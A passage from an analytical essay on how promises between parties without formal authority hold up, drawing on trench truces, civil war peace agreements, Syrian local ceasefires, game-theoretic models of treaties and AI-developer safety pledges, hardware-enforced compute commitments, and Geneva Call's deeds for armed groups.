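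He was telling the British whom to blame. In the notation above, the apology reduced ε. It could do this because he was visible, the British knew that infantry did not control the guns, and nobody had died. Axelrod thinks the apology also showed that the soldiers had come to care about each other's safety, which raised R and made the truces sturdier than the original payoffs would suggest.

Raids ended the system. Headquarters had never been able to check whether a rifleman was trying to hit anyone, and it was easy to deceive. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled. But a raid on the enemy's trench by ten to two hundred men produced either prisoners or casualties, which nobody could fake, so battalions could no longer choose restraint. A battalion that had been raided did not know when the next raid would come, and its own headquarters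 decided how heavily to hit back, so the exchanges no longer died down. British commanders had introduced raids to show the French that they were doing their share, not to stop the truces.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, writing at Good Authority, argues that Axelrod misapplied game theory to the trenches, and notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa made the same point in a 1986 review. The assumption that T exceeds R looks doubtful for an individual soldier. Firing draws attention to him today, and killing one German barely improves his chances in a battle that may never come. If he gains nothing by firing, he needs no threat of retaliation to hold his fire. The truces would then be poor evidence that repetition can make people keep a promise they would gain by breaking. They would still show how a deal can fail when the people who made it do not control everyone who can break it.

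The truces also depended on practical conditions that many unofficial promises lack. Axelrod points out that a battalion was small enough to control its own men and large enough for the enemy to hold it responsible for shots from its sector. Each side could watch the other all day and hit back within minutes. Scientists who promise to avoid an experiment may be unable to see into each other's laboratories or retaliate, in which case the formula gives them little reason to expect the promise to hold.

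### When keeping the deal means disarming

Both battalions kept their rifles during a truce, but many peace agreements require at least one side to give up its weapons. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, reports that between 1940 and 1990, 55% of wars between states were settled at the bargaining table, but only 20% of civil wars were. Yet formal peace talks took place in 17 of the 41 civil wars she studied, and in 94% of those the parties drafted at least a ceasefire.

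Her explanation is that states can sign a peace treaty and keep their own armies. Each can fight again if the other cheats, and may even be stronger after the pause. The sides in a civil war have to share one country afterwards, so they must eventually disband or merge their forces, after which neither can punish a breach.

In the formula, P is what a cheater gets after the deal collapses, and it was low because the victim fought back. Against a disarmed victim, the cheater might get 2.5 instead of 1, which would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. If he would get 3 or more, as he might if he won the war, he will cheat however patient he is.

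Schelling's advice to divide a large bargain into small steps helps less here than on the hillside. Walter grants that two armies could disarm gradually and in turn, but at some point one more step would leave a side unable to defend itself, and its opponent only has to wait for that point. Even a 95% chance of safety may not be enough when the other 5% is annihilation.

Her remedy is a third party that agrees to enforce the terms. In her cases, negotiations always succeeded with such a guarantor and usually failed without one. The guarantor must have its own interest in the peace and enough force to punish either side. It must also show that it means to act, for instance by stationing troops where an attacker would run into them.

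Promises made without authority often avoid this problem because they require less. A local truce, or a pledge to release child soldiers, leaves everyone armed. Such a deal may therefore be self-enforcing where a full settlement of the same war would not be, though it settles less of the conflict.

### Do excluded groups wreck the peace?

Many writers on civil war have argued that a settlement should include every group able to disrupt it. In 1996 Fen Osler Hampson wrote that it was "absolutely essential" for all the warring parties to have a seat at the table. A year later the political scientist Stephen Stedman popularised the word "spoilers" for leaders and parties who believe that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Roy Licklider later warned mediators against "an easy agreement with moderates", which he thought very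 likely to fail.

In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) collected these claims and noticed that their proponents rarely explained how an excluded group's violence would turn the signatories against each other. Kydd and Walter (2002) offer one explanation in *Sabotaging the Peace*, where they model extremists who attack because the moderates on each side are unsure of one another. A government that suffers a bombing during peace talks may wonder whether its negotiating partner approved of the attack, or could have prevented it and did not try. In the formula, ε stood for an accident, such as a stray blast from C, but here an outsider is trying to raise it.

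Nilsson was the first to test statistically whether agreements that include everyone last longer. She used the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records every group that has fought a government in a conflict causing at least 25 battle deaths in a year. She studied 82 peace agreements, each signed by a government and at least one rebel group, in 40 internal conflicts, and tracked fighting from 1989 to 2004.

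She distinguished signatory peace from overall peace, which earlier studies had treated as one. Signatory peace lasts until the government fights a group that signed. Overall peace lasts until the government fights any of the groups, including those that did not sign. In Colombia the government made peace with a guerrilla force called the EPL in 1991, while two larger ones, the FARC and the ELN, fought on. The overall peace had failed by the first year of observation, but the signatory peace lasted 13 years.

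Nilsson compared agreements using a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. The model estimates a hazard ratio, the number by which a characteristic multiplies the risk that peace fails at a given time, if it has lasted until then. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means a risk 50% higher. She controlled for the length and intensity of the conflict, peacekeepers, power sharing and what the parties were fighting over, though the controls varied somewhat between models.

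| Fighting that ends the peace | Comparison | Hazard ratio | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government against any signatory | Agreement leaves a group out, or includes all | 0.75 | No |
| Government against any group | Agreement leaves a group out, or includes all | 1.84 | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Government against a particular group | That group did not sign, or did | 2.00 | Yes, at the 1% level |
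| Government against a particular signatory | Agreement leaves another group out, or does not | 1.14 | No |
| Government against a particular signatory | An excluded group is fighting that year, or none is | 1.05 | No |

Leaving a group out of a deal raised the risk of renewed violence in the conflict as a whole by 84%, but had no detectable effect on whether the signatories kept the peace with each other. The excluded groups did most of the additional fighting, since a group that had not signed was about twice as likely to fight as one that had. In the Philippines, for example, the government made peace with the Moro National Liberation Front in 1996 and kept fighting two other groups. A faction of the Front later took up arms, but Nilsson counts the Front itself as having kept the agreement.

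Her explanation is that the signatories took exclusion into account when they signed. They knew who was missing, and that a group which had refused or failed to reach a deal would probably go on fighting. If they signed anyway, they thought the agreement was worth having on those terms, so they learned nothing new from the violence that followed.

This is plausible but incomplete. In the model above, wrongful blame eventually ends the deal even if A and B know ε exactly when they sign. For peace between the signatories to be as safe with outsiders as without them, something else must also be true. Perhaps the signatories could usually tell who had attacked them, as a government that has fought several rebel groups for years often can. Or perhaps enemies sign a partial deal only when they trust each other unusually well, and that trust makes up for the added danger.

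The second possibility is a selection problem. In a hypothetical set of twenty governments, each could make peace with one rebel group while another fights on. Twelve expect the remaining group to wreck the deal, so they never sign. Eight sign, and seven of their deals hold. Anyone who studied only the signed agreements would conclude that outsiders do little harm, although outsiders had prevented twelve of the twenty possible deals. Nilsson acknowledges that some agreements never materialise because the parties think their prospects are too bleak, and she recommends research on the stage before signing. Her results apply to deals that people thought worth signing, so a mediator could not safely infer from them that any partial deal he pushed through would do as well.

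Selection also affects the comparison between groups. Nilsson estimates that peace lasted about eight years with a group that had signed and two with one that had not, though she calls these figures only indicative. Some of the difference may come from the signature, and some from groups tired of war being the ones that sign. A few groups had stopped fighting before they signed, though Nilsson suggests they may have done so because they expected a deal.

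The finding of no effect on signatories is also less precise than it sounds. The last two rows of the table are based on only 33 cases of renewed fighting with a signatory. Her published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.7 for the effect of an excluded group's fighting, so that fighting could more than double the risk to the signatories' peace, or halve it. The other results depend somewhat on how she set up the analysis. The 84% increase was no longer statistically significant when she counted the parties differently, nor was the doubled risk for non-signatories when she controlled for power sharing. Both estimates kept their direction, and she gives reasons for preferring her main versions.

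A rebel group is a party without authority in the sense used here, so her study bears directly on what such groups promise in a peace agreement. But the other party was always a government, which could offer a share of political, military or territorial power. Agreements that shared such power had about half the risk of failure of those that did not. Private signatories, such as two companies or two scientific societies, have no such power to share. For their promises, the study mainly gives a reason to doubt that one hostile outsider makes an agreement pointless.

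### What outsiders do when signatories deliver

Nilsson studied how groups outside a deal affect peace between its signatories. In *Implementing the Peace*, Joshi and Quinn (2015) looked at how the signatories' implementation of a deal relates to peace with outside groups. They measured how much of each comprehensive peace agreement signed since 1989 the parties had carried out. The more the parties had carried out, the longer peace lasted, both between the signatories and between the government and groups that had not signed.

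This is compatible with the idea that excluded groups go on fighting regardless, because Nilsson compared agreements by who had signed them, while Joshi and Quinn compared them by what happened afterwards. Excluded groups can be more dangerous than signatories on average and still become less dangerous as a government keeps its promises. Joshi and Quinn argue that implementation helps to normalise relations between enemies and deals with the grievances behind the war, some of which an outside group may share. If a government stops abusing a region to keep a promise to one rebel movement, a rival movement in the same region loses a reason to fight, and perhaps some of its recruits.

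*Annualized Implementation Data on Comprehensive Intrastate Peace Accords, 1989–2012* reports a similar but narrower result. It combines eight types of provision into a measure of security sector reform, meaning changes to a country's armed forces, police and similar bodies. Carrying out these reforms was associated with less long-term conflict, both between the parties and between the government and groups outside the accord.

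Cause and effect are hard to separate here. Implementing a deal may reduce fighting with outside groups, but less fighting may also make implementation possible, because a government still fighting an outside group has less money for reform and a good excuse to postpone it. Knowing which came first in each country would help.

This is the evidence on civil wars that applies least well to parties without authority, because passing laws, reforming an army and changing how a region is governed are acts of a state. A rebel group can help by handing in its weapons on time, and private mediators can propose the reforms, but neither can carry them out. This gives unofficial negotiators a reason to care whether a government adopts their terms and then acts on them.

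### Local ceasefires in Syria

Syria's civil war produced many agreements that covered a single town or district while the fighting went on around it. They resemble the trench truces more closely than a national settlement does. *Between the Bombs* (Karakus and Svensson, 2020) identified 106 such agreements from 2011 to 2017 and found that the parties respected 72% of them for the agreed period.

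The Strategy Bridge's *Ceasefires in Syria* reports far less success. It classes 32 of 44 ceasefires since 2012 as failures. Only seven were still in force when the article appeared, and five had led to the rebels' surrender. The two sources counted different sets of agreements and used different standards of success. Two commanders who agree to stop shooting for 48 hours to let ambulances through, and do so, have kept their word, but someone who finds the town in ruins two years later may still count the ceasefire as a failure. The higher success figure is the better guide to whether local enemies can keep a limited promise, but it is weak evidence of whether the promise led to peace.

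Both signatories may honour a ceasefire completely while the next town suffers for it. The Strategy Bridge describes three routes from a ceasefire to a new offensive: one side uses the pause as leverage, one side uses it to buy time, or cooperation collapses. Nilsson observed something related in national agreements, where a government at peace with one group can turn its forces on another.

The terms seem to matter. *Resolution of local conflicts involving armed Islamists*, a later study by Karakus, covers 141 local agreements reached in Syria between 2011 and 2021, about half of them with Islamist groups. Those groups were more receptive when an agreement put humanitarian needs ahead of tactical ones and when it took effect gradually. Gradual steps let each side test the other before risking much. But long sieges and exhausted civilians may also explain why humanitarian terms appealed,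 so the same terms might achieve less in a town that was not starving.

More recent work also treats wars as collections of local relationships. *Ceasefires* (2025), a comparative book, charts Myanmar's ceasefires and war deaths separately for each ethnic armed organisation, so that a national total does not hide a lull in fighting with one of them. Nilsson and Svensson, in *Jihadist Peace*, draw on Syria, Mali, Mauritania and Afghanistan to argue that Islamist civil wars become easier to resolve when both rebels and governments disentangle themselves from wider networks. On this view, a local commander is more likely to settle if he can bargain over his own district and leave out the global cause.

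Karakus and Svensson see promise in informal peacemaking by people inside the country, and their figures show that local deals can hold for a while without a national settlement. But these deals are vulnerable because a Syrian district commander, like a battalion in 1915, usually has a headquarters that can order the next attack. His enemies may believe him and still want to know how long his superiors will let him keep the deal.

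## How a deal between some parties changes what outsiders do

Suppose A and B keep their winter stop. C might carry on as before, blast more, stop as well, or lose money because of a deal it never joined. Economists have a simple model for each of these outcomes, and the models differ mainly in their assumptions about C's gains and losses. Predicting the effect of a real pact requires deciding which assumptions fit the case.

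### Free riding

In a larger example, the hillside has ten quarries instead of three. Each quarry that holds back gives up 2.5 (the unit doesn't matter) and steadies the slope by an amount worth 1 to every quarry, including itself. A quarry that holds back alone therefore has a net loss of 1.5. If all ten hold back, each has a net gain of 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a model of this kind to study how many countries will join a treaty. Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then decide together whether to hold back, while each outsider decides alone. On the hillside, an outsider never holds back, because doing so would leave it 1.5 worse off whatever the others did. If k signatories hold back, each gains k − 2.5, so they benefit only if there are at least three of them.

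The result is a pact of three. Its members gain 0.5 each, the seven outsiders gain 3 each, and no quarry would do better by switching. An outsider that joined would see its gain fall from 3 to 1.5. If a signatory left, the remaining two would lose 0.5 each by continuing their restraint, so they would resume blasting and the one that left would gain nothing. In general, the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above c/d, where c is the cost of restraint to an actor and d is the benefit each actor gets from one actor's restraint.

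This result depends on two assumptions. Outsiders stay out because joining requires the same sacrifice however many others have joined. Signatories stay in because the others would stop holding back if one of them left. If two of the three had instead committed to hold back whatever happened, the third could leave and gain 2 instead of 0.5, so an unconditional promise would shrink the pact.

The pact of three is worth 22.5 to the ten quarries together, and 21 of that goes to the outsiders. Restraint by all ten would be worth 75. If the cost of restraint rose to 8.5, nine quarries would sign, but restraint by all ten would be worth only 15. Barrett concludes that nearly everyone will join a self-enforcing treaty only when there is little to gain from it.

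Barrett also assumes, for the sake of argument, that every signatory keeps its word. This doesn't make the pact any larger, because complete trust between A and B would give C no reason to join them. He finds the same limit of three for these payoffs when the game repeats and signatories may cheat, provided that punishments must be ones the others would want to carry out. The repeated-game condition relies on the threat of permanent breakdown, which this requirement rules out because everyone would prefer to renegotiate.

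Real treaties are often larger than this. The average international environmental agreement has 25 member countries, and more than three-quarters have over five, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. That doesn't refute Barrett, since a large treaty may require very little of its members. But Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small coalitions came from models with particular mathematical forms, which they set out to avoid. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a pact can start small and grow large if its signatories cooperate only partially. They describe a choice between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow ones that do not.

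Barrett wrote about states and warned against applying his theory carelessly to companies. Firms that may lawfully cooperate can sign a contract that a court will enforce, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing. If the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable to negotiate openly at all.

### Replacement

The outsiders in Barrett's model do what they would have done without a pact. But if quarries A and B sell less stone, the price rises and quarry C has a reason to sell more.

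Economists often study this with a model named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as the total rises. Suppose there are three quarries again, the price of a load of stone is 60 minus the number of loads sold, and each load costs 20 to produce. If A and B together sell S loads and C sells q, C's profit is

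q(60 − S − q − 20) = q(40 − S − q).

This is greatest when q = (40 − S)/2. C therefore adds half a load for every load that A and B withdraw.

Without a pact, each quarry sells 10 loads at a price of 30 and makes a profit of 100. Now A and B agree to sell only 6 loads each to reduce blasting. C raises its sales from 10 to 14, which offsets half of their combined cut of 8. Total sales therefore fall by only 4, and the price rises to 34. A and B's profits fall to 84 each, while C's rises to 196.

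The pact does even less for safety if C is careless. If each load from C disturbs the slope twice as much as a load from A or B, C's 4 extra loads do as much damage as the 8 loads A and B gave up, and the hillside is no safer than before. If C's loads disturb the slope even more than that, the pact makes the hillside more dangerous.

Together, m identical outsiders replace m/(m + 1) of the cut, so two replace two-thirds and nine replace nine-tenths. This assumes that they can expand without raising their unit costs, that customers don't care whose stone they buy, and that demand is linear. If C's pit were already at full capacity, C would just sell the same amount at the higher price. The outsiders might also organise themselves. Ray and Vohra study coalitions in which what a group can obtain depends on how everyone else is grouped, and they use a market of three Cournot firms as an example.

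Environmental negotiators use the word "leakage" when outsiders take up an activity that the parties to a deal have given up. According to Barrett, negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had to ensure that production would not move to countries that had not signed. Leakage matters for safety promises too, because a company that withdraws a product does not remove its customers' demand for it.

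### Tipping

In both models so far, restraint by others gives an outsider no additional reason to hold back. Suppose now that it does. Perhaps the quarries that hold back can share the cost of a winter workshop where their crews cut stone by hand, so each additional member lowers the cost for the rest. Among the ten quarries, one that holds back gets k − 3.5 when k others also hold back, and one that keeps blasting gets 0.

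| Number of others holding back | Gain from also holding back: free riding | Gain from also holding back: tipping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 9 | −1.5 | +5.5 |

If three of the ten quarries make a pact, the other seven have no reason to join, because each would lose 0.5 by doing so. If four hold back, an outsider gains 0.5 by joining, the next gains 1.5, and soon all ten have joined and gain 5.5 each. This point, at which enough actors have joined that the rest gain by joining too, is called tipping.

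The four take a risk, however, because with only three others holding back, each loses 0.5 until another quarry follows. They will start only if they expect the rest to join, and the rest will join only if they expect the four to keep holding back until then. A pact of five would leave its members better off even if nobody followed, but someone would first have to find a fifth quarry.

Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, call a group that can bring in everyone else a "tipping set". Tipping requires what they call increasing differences, meaning each actor who joins raises the net gain from joining for all the others. In their example, ten agents are numbered one to ten. An agent that stays out gets 0.91 times its own number, and an agent that joins gets 1 for every other agent that has joined. If agent ten joins, agent one can get 1 by joining instead of 0.91 by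 staying out, so it joins too. Agent two can then get 2 instead of 1.82, so it also joins, and the rest follow in order up to agent nine.

Heal and Kunreuther describe universal membership as an equilibrium, but with the payoffs in their example, agent ten gets 9 for belonging and 9.1 for staying out. Changing 0.91 to 0.89 corrects the slip. Even then, agent ten gives up 8.9 at the start to end with 9, so it gains almost nothing if the cascade succeeds and loses heavily if it fails. The actor best placed to start a cascade may therefore need payment to do so.

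Heal and Kunreuther's main historical case is unleaded petrol. A country that wanted to stop using lead had to find another additive, redesign car engines and adapt its refineries. The United States moved first and solved the first two problems for everyone. Japanese and European carmakers had to build engines for unleaded fuel anyway, because they exported to America. Italian refineries and filling stations adapted several years before Italy formally adopted the fuel, because affluent German tourists arrived in cars that needed it. Heal and Kunreuther admit that nobody has formally studied the costs, but the case shows how one country's early move can make it cheaper for others to follow.

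They think climate negotiations may work the same way, if new technology and fewer untaxed competitors make joining cheaper as membership grows. Their proof also assumes that the cost of staying out, such as a tariff on imports from non-members, eventually exceeds the cost of joining. The European Union had by then adopted a climate policy and recruited some others but not all, so they infer that it was not a tipping set by itself.

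Penalties for staying out can turn free riding into tipping, where outsiders join once enough others have. In the first model, joining costs a quarry 1.5. If each signatory refuses to trade with outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider 0.4, then an outsider facing four signatories loses 1.6 by staying out, so it joins. With only three signatories, it loses 1.2 and stays out. This assumes that refusing to trade costs the signatories nothing, which is seldom true.

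Barrett notes that the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members, but the Kyoto Protocol on climate does not. Barrett adds that protecting the ozone layer was worth so much that every industrial country would have wanted to ban ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country adopted a ban. Heal and Kunreuther attribute Montreal's success to a new technology from the chemical company Du Pont and to payments that compensated poor countries. Montreal's near-universal membership fits all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one of them.

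### A contract that burdens a newcomer

A deal can also cost an outsider money even if nobody asks the outsider to hold back. The economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* (1987). In their example, with the amounts multiplied by 100 for readability, a buyer wants one unit of a good and would pay up to $100 for it. The existing seller can make it for $50. A newcomer may appear later, and its cost is equally likely to be anything between $0 and $100.

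Without a contract, a newcomer enters if its cost is below $50, which happens half the time, and wins the sale at just under $50. Otherwise the seller charges the full $100. The buyer therefore saves $50 half the time, or $25 on average.

The seller now offers a contract under which the buyer pays $75, or $50 in damages if it buys from someone else. The buyer saves $25 for certain, so it is no worse off. But it will switch only if the newcomer charges $25 or less, because $25 plus $50 in damages equals the contract price. A newcomer that could produce for $20 has to sell for $25 instead of $50. One that could produce for $40 stays away, although its costs are lower than the existing seller's.

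The seller's expected profit rises from $25 to $31.25, while the newcomer's falls from $12.50 to about $3.13. The buyer and seller have in effect taxed the newcomer, who was not part of their deal. The tax also wastes about $3.13 on average, because the producer with higher costs sometimes makes the good.

The result depends on the damages clause staying in force when the newcomer arrives. Suppose the newcomer can produce for $40 and offers to sell for $45. The seller would earn only $25 by supplying the good itself, so it would do better to accept $28 in damages and let the buyer switch. The buyer would then pay a total of $73 instead of $75. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, confirm that the possibility of renegotiation alone eliminates Aghion and Bolton's result. The result returns if the seller can also invest in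 lowering its own cost, because high damages encourage it to invest too much and the newcomer must then compete with a lower-cost seller.

Another assumption is that the newcomer cannot make the buyer an offer before the buyer signs. Outsiders often can't, because they don't exist yet or don't know that anyone is negotiating.

Customers may shut out a newcomer without receiving anything in return. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a monopoly with 100 customers and a rival that needs 15 of them to survive. If the monopoly persuades 86 to sign an agreement not to buy from rivals, only 14 are left and no rival will come. A customer that expects the others to sign thinks it gives up nothing by signing too. This is tipping towards an outcome that harms the customers, so a promise that spreads quickly is not necessarily good.

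### Side payments

In the free-riding model, the signatories could pay outsiders to join. A fourth quarry loses 1.5 by joining, but its restraint is worth 1 to each of the other three. If each of them pays it slightly more than 0.5, all four are better off. But the fourth quarry then ends up with a little over 3 and each original signatory with just under 1, so every quarry would rather wait and be paid than sign first.

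In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; journal version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie studied such payments in general. Before a game begins, each player can make binding public offers such as "if these actions are taken, I will pay you this much". Jackson and Wilkie found that, contrary to what many economists expected, these offers often fail to produce an efficient result, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. This is true even when offers are free to make and everyone is fully informed.

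In their example, two players can each contribute to something that benefits both, such as a drainage channel shared by quarries A and B. The first stretch of channel is worth 4 to each quarry, the second is worth another 3 to each, and digging a stretch costs 5. If both dig, each gains 2. If only one digs, it loses 1 and the other gains 4. Without payments, neither digs.

Suppose each offers the other a little over 2 for digging. Each now does better by digging, whatever the other does, and if both dig, the payments cancel out and each gains 2. But A can do better by changing its offers so that only B digs. It promises B a ruinous sum if A digs, which makes it clear that A won't, and a little over 1 if B digs alone. B now gains slightly by digging and A gains almost 3, but together they gain only 3 instead of 4.

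Earlier models reached efficient results because they only let players match each other's contributions, which ruled out offers of this kind. Jackson and Wilkie also found that side payments can support efficient outcomes when there are three or more players, though they do not guarantee them. Roughly, if A changes its offers to suit itself, the offers that B and C have made to each other still stand and can make the change unprofitable. For two players, *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports that taking turns to make offers allows more efficient outcomes, in a certain sense, than making them simultaneously.

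All of this assumes that a court will enforce the offers and can observe what the players did. These conditions may hold when a company offers to pay a supplier, but they probably don't when a rebel commander offers a rival money for sparing a village.

### Conditional commitments

A promise can depend on another promise instead of on a payment. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) asked how much two players could achieve with such promises in a single encounter, with no later chance to retaliate.

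One example is a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma, where each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive. Each may hire a lawyer, who is either tough or flexible, and each lawyer knows which type the other is. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else. Whatever the other spouse does, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative. If both spouses hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

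The theorem generalises this to any two-player game. A suitable set of voluntary conditional commitments can produce, as an equilibrium, any feasible result that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. These results include full cooperation but also many poor outcomes, so the theorem cannot be used to predict what people will do with such commitments. Kalai and colleagues call their commitment devices mathematical constructs that may not be "natural" in real life.

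Conditional promises can also be circular. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If one player promises to match the other's action and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. The flexible lawyer looks at which lawyer the other side has hired, which determines what both will do.

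So each side must be able to see what the other has committed to. Take the payoffs from the repeated winter game, where mutual restraint was worth 3, mutual blasting 1, and blasting while the other held back 5. Suppose a tough lawyer can pass as flexible with probability q. Hiring one against a flexible opponent is worth an average of 5q + (1 − q). This exceeds 3 when q is above one half, so the arrangement can hold despite some deception, but it fails if the other side is fooled more than half the time.

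*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players with private information, who can promise to reveal it only if the other side meets their conditions. In some of the paper's examples, this allows an efficient outcome that unconditional disclosure does not. Two laboratories that are each unwilling to publish their accident records first might exchange them on such terms.

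### Safety pledges in a race

*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, uses a similar model to study competition between AI developers. The first developer to finish wins a prize, and each can work safely or cut corners. Cutting corners makes a developer s times faster, but with probability p it ends in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

Suppose the prize is large, close and worth 1, and earnings are measured per unit of time. Two safe developers share the prize and earn 1/2 each. Two that cut corners earn s(1 − p)/2 each, so both would do better by being safe if p > 1 − 1/s. But a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival takes the whole prize and earns s(1 − p), while the rival earns practically nothing. In a population where developers copy whoever is doing well, safe conduct prevails only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5,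 the two thresholds are about 33% and 78%. When p is between them, developers tend to cut corners, although all would gain if none did.

A later paper by Han and colleagues, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), adds pledges. Developers can pledge to work safely or decline to, and other developers or an institution punish only those who break a pledge. The paper reports that this improves the outcome in all the short races it considers, whereas punishing every risk-taker can do harm when the risk is low. The result depends on someone being able to detect and punish broken pledges. The payoffs also leave out harm to the public, so "low risk" in the model means low risk for developers only.

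A developer's safety pledge can persuade a rival to be safe if the pledge depends on the rival doing the same. Suppose that s is 1.5 and p is 50% in the basic race. If one developer pledges to be safe whatever happens, its rival earns 0.75 by cutting corners and 0.5 by being safe, so the rival cuts corners. If the first developer will be safe only if the rival is, the rival can expect 0.375 from cutting corners and 0.5 from being safe, so it does better to join. The drawback is that both cut corners if the rival refuses or does not believe the promise.

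Dasdan (2025) doubts that pledges can change the race. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary single-author paper written with AI tools, argues that AI development is a many-player dilemma in which each developer does better by racing, whatever the others do, and that nobody can verify restraint. If both claims are true, the free-riding model applies and outsiders will stay out of a deal. But both are assumptions about incentives and technology, and a conditional pledge or better verification would change them.

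### Hardware that holds its owner to a promise

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical means of verification in which each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and possibly disable the chip for good. The second processor could certify, for example, that a company had used less than a stated amount of computation to train a model, without revealing anything else about the model.

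The owner could also impose a rule on its own chips for a fixed period, such as a limit on the size of training runs. It could not lift the rule early, and others could check that it was in force. Petrie and colleagues call this a binding commitment. It would give a company, without a court, some of the benefit that Schelling saw in the right to be sued. A rival would no longer have to trust the company's intentions or its accounts of what happens in its data centres.

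Two companies could agree that each will bind its chips if the other does. Petrie and colleagues say that this condition is difficult to build into the chips. They suggest that the companies take turns, each binding a small part of its stock and waiting for the other to do the same, so that neither gets far ahead. Each would also renew its commitment before the old one ran out, so the other would have warning if it decided not to renew.

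The third part of the proposal, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), models two powers that have agreed to restrict AI development. Either may cheat in secret, and once the other finds out, both race without limits. Petrie and colleagues report that the agreement is stable if cheating gives at most a 75% chance of winning, an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is less than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives nearly the same threshold. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating at these limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, times as much as keeping the agreement.

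Faster detection helps in this model because it leaves the cheater with a smaller lead. But the model has only two players. A third developer that never joined could cause the catastrophe by itself, or overtake the other two while they held back, and either possibility would make the agreement less valuable to them.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the hardware is feasible, but they expect a secure version to take years and early ones to involve compromises. The processor also could not detect whether someone looking for a software flaw meant to repair it or exploit it. Ordinary chips would remain in circulation, and a state that can manufacture chips could resume making them without the enclosure. A company's commitment would therefore cover only the chips it had bound, and its rivals would need another way to find out how many more it had.

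## How an armed group's promise puts pressure on its government

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, but only states can join it. Rebel groups also lay mines, and those that wanted to stop had no treaty to sign. Campaigners against landmines therefore founded Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that since 2000 has offered armed groups their own document to sign, the Deed of Commitment.

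A deed covers only the group that signs it, so the government it is fighting is as free to use mines as before. But once the rebels have renounced a weapon that keeps maiming civilians after the fighting stops, the government may be embarrassed to stay outside the treaty. A few governments have joined after rebels signed, though it is hard to tell whether the rebels' promise was the reason.

### What a group signs

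Geneva Call's mine deed bans a group that signs it from using, making, acquiring, storing or passing on any device that explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes near. The group must destroy its stocks, help to clear mined land, give its commanders the necessary orders and discipline anyone who disobeys. The group also agrees to let Geneva Call inspect any area where there may be mines and publicise whether the group has kept its word, and promises to encourage other armed groups to sign.

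The group's political and military leaders usually sign a deed of commitment in the room of Geneva's city hall where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* describes the deeds as unilateral declarations. The legal force of such declarations is disputed when an armed group makes them. To sign, a group must also have a chain of command that carries orders to every level, and it must be possible for Geneva Call's staff to enter the territory the group controls. A sincere leader therefore cannot sign if his commanders ignore him.

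Geneva Call has since added deeds on protecting children (2010), sexual violence (2012), health care (2018) and starvation (2021). According to Geneva Call's *About us*, more than 60 groups had signed at least one deed by January 2019, out of over 120 that it had engaged. In a worldwide survey of armed groups, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2025) found that 92 groups, or 25%, fully control territory, which implies about 370 groups in all. Signatories are thus a small minority, and some of them no longer exist. According to Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), certain groups in some places were open to applying humanitarian norms even as overall adherence appeared inconsistent.

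### How Geneva Call checks

Bongard and Somer (2011), in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, explain that Geneva Call monitors armed groups' compliance through the groups' own reports, information from others such as journalists and aid organisations, and field visits. Both worked for Geneva Call, so they had inside knowledge and a reason to present the organisation well. Of the 41 groups that had signed the mine deed by then, 38 had reported on their actions and 29 had received a visit. Nineteen were no longer active because they had dissolved, given up fighting or joined a government.

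Geneva Call can decide by itself to send investigators, because an armed group consents to inspections when it signs. Under the Ottawa Convention, a majority of member states must vote to send a mission to a country that objects. The member states had never sent one, despite credible allegations against several of them.

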